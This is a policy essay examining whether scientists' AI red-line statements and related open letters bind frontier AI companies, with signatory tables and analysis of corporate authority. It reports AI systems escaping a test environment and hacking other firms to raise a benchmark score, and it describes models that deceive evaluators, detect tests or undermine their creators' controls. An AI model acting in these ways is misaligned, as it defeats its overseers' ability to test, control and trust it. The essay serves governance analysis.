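# Whether scientists' AI red-line statements bind the companies building frontier models

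## What the red-line statements say and how a text can bind a company

An AI red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or on what people may use it for, that applies regardless of the benefit of crossing it. A red-line statement is a public proposal for red lines or a public appeal for governments to set them. Since 2023, scientists from China and Western countries have met five times to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and signed a public statement each time. In the first four, they proposed red lines or pressed for their adoption. In the fifth, they instead asked for levels of capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. In September 2025, a much larger group, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched an appeal for red lines during the United Nations General Assembly.

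The red-line statements concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and China's Z.ai. Most of these companies have not signed as companies, though some of their employees and several Chinese founders have signed personally. A personal signature commits only the signer, even when the employer's name appears beside it, whereas a corporate signature comes from someone with the authority to commit the company. Because so few companies have signed, it is not obvious that the statements constrain what a frontier developer trains or releases.

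### The five dialogues

The meetings are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. They are a Track II dialogue, meaning talks among experts from different countries who do not speak for their governments. The best-known precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Four computer scientists convened the first IDAIS meeting: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both Turing Award winners, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum supports the series and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

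The signatories met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. IDAIS (2023) recommended that governments register models above a certain capability, require independent audits of their developers, and define red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them, along with all its copies. It named no red lines itself, but called for developers to convince regulators before release, and in the most advanced cases during training, that a system would not cross them. Russell, who heads the Berkeley research centre CHAI, said in its press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) that developers who cannot show that their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

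IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024, lists five red lines and proposes a plan for enforcing them. Under the plan, a country would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met a shared standard. The signatories called the list incomplete and promised to build on it at later meetings.

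IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, refers back to the Beijing red lines and proposes three measures: international agreements for AI emergencies, research into ways of verifying what developers and states claim, and a "safety assurance framework". Under the framework, governments would set early-warning thresholds somewhat short of the red lines. A developer whose model crossed one would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories suggested that states could require approval from independent experts before further training or release.

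The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Its signatories wanted governments to require safety assurance from developers, an international body to coordinate verifiable red lines, and more research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, notes that earlier statements put most of the risks in the future, while the Shanghai text describes some systems as already able and inclined to undermine their creators' controls.

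The London declaration of April 2026 was narrower and more urgent. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell signed again. The text, which Tsinghua's AI industry institute published in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), concerns cyberattacks and biological misuse by people outside government. The signatories expected attackers with minimal resources to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to set those levels in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

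After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists also took their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. The organisers' account of Beijing mentions enthusiasm from the officials but no commitment by an executive at either meeting.

### The Beijing red lines, one by one

Whether a company could obey each Beijing line depends on what kind of limit it is. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by Russell and eight co-authors, separates unacceptable uses, which are things people do with AI, from unacceptable behaviours, which are things a system must not do even to help with a legitimate request. Its example of an unacceptable behaviour is an AI agent spying through webcams because this would help it finish a task.

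A further kind of limit is the capability limit, which a company breaches by building a system that *could* do the forbidden thing, even if it never releases the system. A company can meet a behaviour limit by training the system to refuse, and a use limit by policing its customers. Capability limits therefore apply during training, and the others mostly at release.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit is on capability, and the signatories also applied it to creating new systems of similar or greater ability. Copying is fairly easy to test. Evaluators can put a model on a sealed-off network with the tools an agent would normally have and watch whether it gets a copy of itself running on another machine. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable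 risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, treats self-replication as one of the more definable lines because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. Improvement is harder to define. A model that writes training code on an engineer's instructions has approval and assistance of a sort. The signatories did not settle whether one instruction to make the next model better covers a week of unattended work, and a developer under time pressure would presumably decide that it does.

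**Power seeking.** No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This limits behaviour, but what it forbids depends on how "unduly" is interpreted. The OECD essay asks whether a persuasive answer would count, or gathering computing power for a harmless goal that a user had set. It suggests forbidding actions that leave the system substantially more capable of achieving goals later on. That seems too broad, since an agent that installs software or opens an account on request might well break the rule. The essay also suggests a list of special cases, which looks more usable because a company could test against it, but the Beijing text has no such list.

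**Assisting weapon development.** No system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The harm passes through a human user, so the line resembles a use limit, but it restricts how much the system adds to what people can do. Evaluators call this uplift and measure it by giving some participants the model and others only the internet, then having both groups attempt the same task. The London signatories cited controlled studies that found substantial uplift in writing virology protocols. A company can therefore test for this line, though it has to decide what "substantially" means and whom to test. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum think advice on such weapons is hard to define, because what counts as effective depends on the user's intentions and background knowledge. A model might give a novice nothing usable and still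 save a trained virologist months. The line also forbids systems to violate the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which is odd because those treaties bind states.

**Cyberattacks.** The Beijing signatories said no AI system should be able to "autonomously" carry out a cyberattack that causes heavy financial losses or comparable damage. This is again a limit on capability. Developers can test for it on simulated networks, but they or someone else must then estimate what the same attack would cost a real hospital or bank. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. That description comes close to the Beijing limit, though the London signatories did not say the limit had been crossed, and it is debatable whether the systems they described act "autonomously".

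**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross one of the other four lines. This capability limit protects the tests for the other four, but it is the hardest to test for, because a model that had crossed it would look in the test like one that had not. Developers can look for partial signs, such as a model that acts differently when it can tell it is being evaluated. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the government-backed scientific report of that name, lists among the report's findings that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, which makes the evaluations less reliable. The word "consistently" also sets a high bar, so a single lie that the developer catches would not breach the line.

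There is some practical evidence of which of these lines evaluators can work with. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators, along with a report in which researchers checked 18 leading models against them. Concordia AI's list of the categories includes self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI, biological and chemical risks, hacking, and strategic deception. Power seeking is not listed by name, but persuasion and collusion between systems are, and they cover parts of it.

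A test of this kind can find a violation, but the signatories in Beijing asked for more. They put the onus on developers "to convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, draws the same distinction in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*: companies mostly check for dangerous capabilities that they hope not to see, which differs from verifying that a system is safe. According to the OECD essay, developers of many current language models "probably" cannot provide the stronger kind of proof, because the models' inner workings are too opaque for confident numerical guarantees. And because the models learn by imitating human text, a better analysis might well show that they *would* cross the line. Developers must also allow for users who deliberately search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, so a low average error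 rate is weak evidence that a model is safe.

The essay treats this as a reason to change how developers build AI rather than to drop the demand. It draws a comparison with nuclear regulators, who set the acceptable failure rate first and leave would-be operators to find a design that meets it. The comparison is fair up to a point, but nuclear regulators can refuse a licence. Unless someone has similar power over AI developers, they will ignore a standard of proof that none of them can meet.

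### Whom the statements address

The editors of AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, class the Beijing, Oxford and Venice texts as applying primarily to government. The wording of the statements supports this classification. They call on governments to register models, require audits and set conditions for market access, and they mention developers mainly as those whom governments should compel.

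The statements have demanded from the start that developers prove safety, but the details have changed. The Oxford statement wanted developers to prove it to the regulator. The Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers but doesn't specify who should receive the proof or what happens to a developer who fails. Under the Venice statement, "domestic authorities" would receive the proof, outside auditors would check it, and states could let independent experts block further training or release. The Shanghai signatories again asked for mandatory testing and monitoring.

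The first three statements contain few requests that a company could act on directly. The main exception is the call, made at Oxford and again in Beijing, for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The London statement contains many more such requests. Its signatories want developers to give verified defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills, check users' identities, and filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for models that anyone can download. A frontier developer could adopt all of these measures without waiting for a law.

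The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 instead urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Companies would eventually be subject to this agreement, which should make all providers of advanced AI "accountable to shared thresholds". The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society run the appeal, which now has more than 300 prominent signatories and the support of over 90 organisations.

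The Call does not specify any red lines. In a list of questions and answers, the organisers give examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches, on mass surveillance and on systems that nobody can switch off, but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific one. A critic posting as habryka objected that what the lines are is the central question. Segerie, who directs the French centre, replied that exact wording is finicky and has to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. That is a sensible answer for a diplomatic campaign, because a former president and a computer scientist can sign the same text without first agreeing on what counts as self-replication. But it leaves companies without a specific line that they could break. *AI red lines*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, still lists identifying good red lines as work to be done, and its author also doubts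 that any sharp jump or warning shot will tell people when AI has become too dangerous.

Since the Beijing statement, the limit on cyberattacks has moved from what companies may train to what they may release. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to be *able* to carry out a serious cyberattack by itself. The organisers' corresponding example in the Call forbids the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, and their example on weapons of mass destruction forbids deployment. The London signatories likewise asked for testing, delay and restricted access, and did not ask developers to stop building models with these skills. A company that trains a model capable of such an attack and keeps it in-house, or shares it only with vetted defenders, would breach the Beijing line but could comply with both later versions. The Call's example on self-replication still covers development as well as deployment.

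### Four ways a text can bind a company

A statement by scientists has no force over a company by itself. It can gain some force in four ways, which differ in who can punish a breach and how easily the company can withdraw.

Law binds a company most strongly. A legislature or regulator turns a red line into a legal duty, and a court or agency can then fine the company or keep its product off the market. The company cannot rewrite the rule, although it can lobby against it or move to another jurisdiction. Most of what the IDAIS signatories ask for would be done through law.

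The next kind of text is a company's own public promise. The main examples are the Seoul commitments and the AIIA commitments. In the Seoul commitments, companies made voluntary promises on frontier AI safety to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Chinese companies have signed the AIIA commitments since December 2024 under China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. Outsiders can compare a promise with what the company later does, but they can seldom see enough to be sure it was kept, and the usual penalty for breaking it is embarrassment. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly, and wants scientists to work out how independent checks could run without exposing trade secrets.

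Internal rules affect decisions more directly, because employees have to follow them before the company releases a model. For frontier developers the central document is the safety framework, in which a company publishes the risks it tests for, the thresholds of capability or risk it has set, and the safeguard, delay or halt required when a model reaches one. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cite OpenAI's framework, under which the company would halt further development of a model with critical hacking ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. This is about as close to a red line as a company document gets, but the company can still amend its own framework.

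The last route is reputation and staff pressure. Even without a rule, a company may keep to a limit because customers, journalists or its own engineers would make trouble if it did not. According to the organisers of the Call, more than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in early 2026 urging their firms to uphold limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had just defended. Such pressure can build within days, but it is stronger on some problems than on others. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* quotes a report based on interviews with people who test AI models. They said commercial incentives lead large technology companies to favour tests for problems that could damage their reputation over tests for problems that might do more harm to society. A slow rise in a model's ability to deceive its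 testers, for example, probably won't make headlines as quickly as a chatbot that insults people.

If a personal signature on a red-line statement influences a company at all, it does so through staff pressure and reputation. It may then affect the company's internal rules if the signer also helps write them.

### Three tests for influence

A developer could hold back a model because it is too good at hacking, exactly as the IDAIS signatories had asked, without their statement having influenced the decision. Three things should be true before we say that a statement constrained a decision.

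The company's rules or stated reasons should draw on the red line. A citation would be the best evidence of this, and distinctive wording that appeared first in the statement would be decent evidence. A shared subject is weak evidence, because scientists have also taken ideas from companies. Anthropic published its first safety framework, a "responsible scaling policy", in September 2023, before any IDAIS statement, and the Venice signatories said their own proposal built on such policies. When a framework and a statement both mention biological weapons, either may have drawn on the other, or both may have drawn on older research.

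The decision should also have required the company to give up something, such as revenue, time, a customer or a capability it wanted. Otherwise the line may only describe what the company meant to do anyway. Russell and his co-authors at the World Economic Forum similarly say that a good red line should be hard enough to comply with that simple output filters will not do. A statement that fails this test of sacrifice may still have had an influence that nobody can demonstrate, because if a line deters a company from ever starting a project, there is no cancelled launch to point to.

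Finally, no other cause should explain the decision better. Companies also delay models because they lack computing power, the product is not good enough, a regulator is asking questions or a rival has changed its schedule. The most convincing evidence would be internal records of the options considered, or a comparison with a similar company that had made no such commitment. Outsiders usually have only the reasons the company chose to give.

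The dispute behind the staff letter shows that a company can pass one test without passing the others. According to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance in a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. With that much money at stake, Anthropic easily passes the cost test. But the restrictions were its own terms, and neither subject is among the five Beijing lines. Both resemble examples that accompany the Global Call, whose organisers cite Anthropic's refusal to drop the restrictions as a sign that limits on AI are achievable and do not claim to have caused it. Nothing in their account connects the decision to a red-line statement.

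## Which company staff and executives take part and sign

If a personal signature works on a company through its staff and reputation, it matters who has signed and how senior they are. About fifty employees of large AI companies have signed the Global Call, and five people with posts at frontier developers have signed an IDAIS statement. No chief executive of an American frontier developer is in either group, though several have signed other texts on the dangers of AI. Most of the Chinese signatures come from the founders of one company, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Google, so it counts as American here.)

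### The IDAIS lists

IDAIS lists most signatories' positions beside their names. The table shows the people with company positions. It leaves out people from safety organisations such as FAR.AI and Concordia AI. It also leaves out Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who founded a startup called Oasis Lab.

| Meeting | Signatory | Post | Frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None | | |
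| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng | Founder and chief executive, Zhipu | Yes |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Li Hang | Head of research, ByteDance | Yes |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | No |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Tian Suning | Chairman, AsiaInfo and China Broadband Capital | No |
| Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie | Chief scientist, Zhipu | Yes |
| Venice, September 2024 | Sam Bowman | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | Yes |
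| Shanghai, July 2025 | Sam Bowman | Member of technical staff, Anthropic | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Zhu Yibo | Co-founder, StepFun | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Dan Hendrycks | Adviser, xAI and Scale AI | xAI only |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Tian Tian | Chief executive, RealAI | No |

The Shanghai rows are less certain than the others. For the first three meetings, IDAIS identifies the signatories on a page hosted by FAR.AI, a research non-profit whose chief executive is himself a signatory. That page lists only one Shanghai signatory, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. The other Shanghai names come from an unofficial copy of the IDAIS website. The copy agrees with the FAR.AI page on every company signatory in Beijing and Venice, so it is probably right about Shanghai too, although only the FAR.AI page lists Ya-Qin Zhang and Dawn Song as signatories in Venice.

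The table does not include the London declaration. The four conveners of that declaration signed it, and none of them works for a frontier developer, but company staff may also have signed.

People at frontier developers have never made up more than a small share of the signatories. On the copied lists, they account for two of 24 names in Beijing, two of 31 in Venice and two of 32 in Shanghai. These counts exclude Hendrycks, who advises xAI but whose main job is running the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

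Two people from frontier developers signed the Beijing red lines, both from Chinese companies. Nobody with a post at an American frontier developer signed. Zhang Peng's signature is probably the most significant in the table because, as Zhipu's chief executive, he can commit the company. But he signed as one of 24 scientists and executives, and Zhipu made its corporate pledge separately when it joined the Seoul commitments two months later.

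Bowman's rank is harder to judge because Anthropic and OpenAI give the title "member of technical staff" to researchers and engineers of very different seniority. He is also an associate professor at New York University, and Tang Jie is a professor at Tsinghua. Both lists show the university post beside the company one, so a reader can't tell in which capacity either of them signed, and they may not have had to specify one.

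Some Chinese institutions that train large models are not companies, so they don't appear in the table. Among them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory, has the most signatories. Its founding chairman, chairman and director all signed in Beijing. Researchers from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory signed in Venice and Shanghai. The Shanghai list also includes Wei Kai and Hu Naying, who both chair groups within the industry alliance behind the AIIA commitments. Their signatures may matter more for the Chinese industry as a whole than a single founder's.

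### The Global Call and the Superintelligence Statement

Signing the Global Call is much easier than getting into an IDAIS meeting. People and organisations fill in a form on the campaign's website, and the organisers review each entry before they publish it. They ask for signatories "of significant standing or achievement", but they have also published the names of students, schoolteachers and a parish priest. An ordinary engineer at Google or Meta could probably sign.

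The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists its best-known signatories on its front page and the rest on a separate page, *Individual Signatories*. Across the two pages, 52 signatories give a current job at one of the companies below, 32 of them at Google or Google DeepMind. The count excludes former employees, outside advisers and one consultant to Google's parent company.

The last column covers a more demanding text, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit that ran the statement, counted the signatories at eight companies.

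| Company | Global Call: current staff | Most senior post among them | Superintelligence Statement: current staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 18 | Principal scientist (Ian Goodfellow) | 5 |
| Google, other divisions | 14 | Director of engineering (Peter Norvig) | No count |
| Anthropic | 9 | Chief information security officer (Jason Clinton) | 6 |
| OpenAI | 6 | Co-founder (Wojciech Zaremba) and chief scientist (Jakub Pachocki) | 4 |
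| Microsoft | 3 | Senior principal researcher (Kate Crawford) | No count |
| Meta | 1 | Software engineer | 0 |
| Z.ai | 1 | Founder (Tang Jie) | Chief executive (Zhang Peng) |
| xAI | 0 | | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | | 0 |

These are small numbers for companies of this size, given that Google's parent has well over 100,000 employees. People who work on AI safety are also overrepresented among the signatories. Four of the 18 at Google DeepMind have job titles that mention the safety or alignment of artificial general intelligence, and others on the list are known for similar work. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads the team that stress-tests the company's alignment methods. One of OpenAI's six is an engineer in safety systems, and another leads research on interpreting what goes on inside models. Many of these people presumably worried about advanced AI before they saw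 the Call, so their signatures are weak evidence that it persuaded anyone.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines attracted some senior people. Pachocki runs OpenAI's research, and Clinton is responsible for keeping Anthropic's models from being stolen. The Call's launch press release named Zaremba, Goodfellow and Clinton as examples of its industry signatories. It didn't name Pachocki, who would have been an obvious choice, so he may have signed later.

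According to the Future of Life Institute, nobody from the leadership of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed the Superintelligence Statement. The difference between the two texts may explain why. The Global Call names no specific red lines, so a chief scientist can support it without objecting to anything the company is doing. The Superintelligence Statement calls for a halt to developing superintelligence, which several of these companies openly say they are trying to build. An executive who signed it would be asking the government to stop the company's main project. The 15 employees who did sign were in effect asking for the same thing.

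Z.ai is the only frontier developer that signed the Call as an organisation. No American frontier developer has gone that far. The other signatory organisations are mostly non-profits, with a few small firms such as Conjecture, a London AI startup. The organisers don't explain what authority someone needs to sign for an organisation, but Z.ai's founder also signed personally, so an employee probably didn't sign without the company's knowledge.

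Z.ai promised little by signing, because the Call does not commit signatories to any limits on what they train or release. If China's government proposed a binding red line, Z.ai would find it awkward to lobby against the idea in general, but it could still argue that the particular line was in the wrong place.

### What American chief executives have signed

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as did those of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI. The statement is a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. It assigns no specific actions to anyone, so a company could sign it and start its largest training run the next day without contradicting it.

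Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow and Peter Norvig signed both the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the 2023 statement.

In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed a more detailed set of voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Unlike anything in the tables above, these standards were signed by American frontier developers as companies. They commit the companies to procedures but do not oblige anyone to stop training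 a model, even if an audit finds it extremely dangerous.

LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that, under the plan, the White House now expects internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees a month later. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

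Company researchers have also helped set research priorities. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference in Singapore in the spring of 2025, lists areas for safety research. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta attended, so the text involved a wider range of American companies than any IDAIS statement. Companies can easily support a research agenda, since they may well use the results and don't have to give up a product to get them.

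### Whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions of international affairs, published ten principles for AI. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles held in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported that about 30 industry figures were invited, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. After the meeting, the foundation developed the text in confidential talks with the participants.

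Press reports disagree about whether the companies signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes the principles as "developed with" the companies. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports only that company representatives were present when the foundation published them.

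The best evidence is *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), an announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles. It mentions no signatories. It describes the guests at a Buckingham Palace reception as people who "contributed to the development of the Principles", and lists participants from six named technology companies among them. It also quotes George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, welcoming the text. If OpenAI had signed, this would have been the natural place to mention it. On this evidence, company people helped to write the principles and some executives praised them in public, but no company has signed them. The BBC may have used "signatories" loosely for everyone who took part.

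The principles contain little that a company could breach. Constantin (2026) summarises them in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*: AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, caution at the frontier is common sense, and people should share the benefits and burdens fairly. The foundation says it wanted to state human values and limits that people could use to judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation.

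One principle might come closer to a red line, depending on its wording. According to ABC News, it requires that humans always be in control of the technology, which would rule out some systems altogether. Constantin's version requires that humans stay *accountable* where the stakes are highest, and the foundation's own summary also refers to accountability. A company can meet that requirement by naming a responsible manager, even if the manager has no practical way to stop the system.

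Hassabis was more definite at the launch. He said developers should build AI as a tool for science and progress, not as an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity" that people might lose control to. That is at least a recognisable limit on what to build, and it came from the co-founder of a frontier developer. But he made the remark at a reception and didn't describe any test that Google DeepMind would apply.

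The first IDAIS meeting took place in 2023 at Ditchley Park, the same foundation's country house. The public list of names from that meeting included no frontier developer. Three years later, the foundation involved most of the big American developers but did not publish a list of names.

### Do Chinese founders sign while American leaders stay away?

The IDAIS lists suggest that Chinese founders sign, while only staff, not leaders, sign from American companies. The Superintelligence Statement fits this pattern, with signatures from Z.ai's chief executive and 15 employees of American companies, but the rest of the evidence fits it less well.

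People at Chinese frontier developers gave six personal signatures across the four IDAIS lists, the Global Call and the Superintelligence Statement, and four of the six came from Z.ai. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Z.ai signed twice each, while Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Zhu Yibo of StepFun signed once each. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which make some of China's best-known models, is on any of the six lists. Z.ai's enthusiasm is therefore not good evidence of the attitude of Chinese companies in general.

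Z.ai's academic connections may explain its participation better than its nationality does. The company grew out of Tsinghua University, where Tang is still a professor and where two of the four IDAIS conveners, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, also teach. Z.ai's Zhang and Tang may have signed partly because trusted colleagues asked them. Founders elsewhere in China might be just as willing to sign but never have been asked.

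Some leaders of American AI companies have signed public statements about limiting AI. OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist signed the Global Call. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier". This July 2026 statement by AI company employees asks the American government to help build the means to slow AI development.

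What a text asks for seems to predict American signatures better.

| Text | Main request | Most senior signatories at American frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement, 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Chief executives |
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Keep AI from crossing five stated red lines | None |
| IDAIS Venice and Shanghai, 2024 and 2025 | Require proof of safety, set thresholds or agree red lines | A member of technical staff |
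| Global Call, 2025 | Agree on red lines, which the text leaves open | A co-founder and a chief scientist |
| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Ban superintelligence until stated conditions hold | Staff below the leadership |
| White House commitment, 2026 | Adopt audits and internal controls | Chief executives, for their companies |

Leaders of American companies have signed texts that express concern, ask governments for an unspecified agreement, or commit their companies to procedures, but not the two that prohibit building something specific. This makes sense commercially, since a specific prohibition could later require a company to give up a product.

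This rule was drawn from a handful of texts and checked against those same texts. Venice and Shanghai fit it only loosely, because American executives are missing from both even though neither text has a list of prohibitions as specific as Beijing's. The organisers may never have invited them. A better test would be for organisers to openly ask the chief executives of every frontier developer to sign a text with specific red lines, and to publish their answers.

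The American signatories on the lists range from a co-founder to ordinary software engineers, but everyone from a Chinese frontier developer is a founder or a head of research. Chinese employees may be less free to sign without permission. The organisers may also have approached only senior people, or an English-language web form may have spread mainly through American and European networks. We can therefore infer something about a few founders from the Chinese signatures, but almost nothing about what the engineers who train the models think.

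### Who is missing from the lists

Signature lists name only the people who agreed to sign. A company that appears on none of them may have refused an invitation or never received one. DeepSeek's absence from the signatories of the Beijing red lines would be evidence about its intentions only if it had been asked to support them and declined.

People also take part without signing. The organisers' account of the Shanghai dialogue names Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host the event, among the prominent attendees. Two of the laboratory's researchers are on the copied list of signatories, but Zhou is not. He may have disagreed with the text or felt that the head of a state-backed laboratory shouldn't sign it, or the copy may be incomplete. Researchers from American and Asian frontier companies have also attended workshops on the Global Call, but its organisers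 don't name them. Someone who helps define self-replication at a workshop and then writes a company's safety tests could have more influence than a signatory who gives the text no further thought.

The signatory lists also don't record whether the signer's employer approved. Clinton may have cleared his signature with Anthropic's leadership or only told them afterwards. An approved signature would be closer to a company statement, while one given against a manager's wishes would be better evidence of pressure from staff.

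The jobs listed for signatories can be out of date or incomplete. The Center for AI Safety's list still gives Mustafa Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI, which he left for Microsoft in 2024. Other signatories may have listed a university post but not a part-time company job, and would therefore be missing from the counts above.

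## What a personal signature can change inside a company

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and more than a thousand other people who work at AI companies signed a statement about slowing the development of AI. Amodei did not sign on Anthropic's behalf, though he could have, and his signature did not oblige the company to do anything. In September he published an essay committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they had started by November.

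### Who has the authority to commit a company

As a rule, an employee can commit an employer only if the employer has given them the authority to do so, or has led outsiders to think it has. Companies authorise some people to sign contracts and others to speak to the press, but very few to make promises about which models they will train. Readers of an open letter have no good reason to assume that an engineer who signs it has that authority. Many signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Amodei signed in July, also added comments. According to a notice on the website, these were written in a personal capacity and do not necessarily represent any company's views.

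Even if the signature did count as the company's own, most of these statements are requests to governments, which a company could hardly break.

A large training run uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers, so the chief executive, or a senior executive acting on their behalf, normally decides whether to start one. More people have a say in a release, including safety testers, security staff and lawyers, but most of them only advise. The board can overrule or replace the chief executive, but it seldom considers the details of a single model.

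A researcher can refuse a task, raise an objection, resign or write an unwelcome test report. The test report probably matters most, because the company's safety framework may require a response to it. But a researcher can't stop a training run that colleagues are willing to continue.

A security chief has more influence over the decision. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who signed the Global Call, is responsible for protecting the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If a security chief reports that a thief could steal the weights, the company has a reason to wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic named the security of its weights as one of two main reasons for delaying a training run in November 2026. A security chief can therefore help delay a model through professional judgement, but not by signing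 a public statement.

Founders' authority varies more, because it depends on a current post, a board seat or a block of shares rather than on the title. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also its chief science officer and presumably has a direct say in what it trains. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba appears on the July list as head of AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, which suggests he has less say over the next model. A chief executive can normally sign for the whole company, but the text has to make clear that the signature is meant to do so.

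### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. The agents were trying to raise their score on a hacking test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" came out a week later.

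The signatories argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need to buy time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that a deliberate slowdown would require.

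This statement names no limit or threshold, so it is not a red-line statement, and it doesn't call for a slowdown now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the signatories he had talked to wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause.

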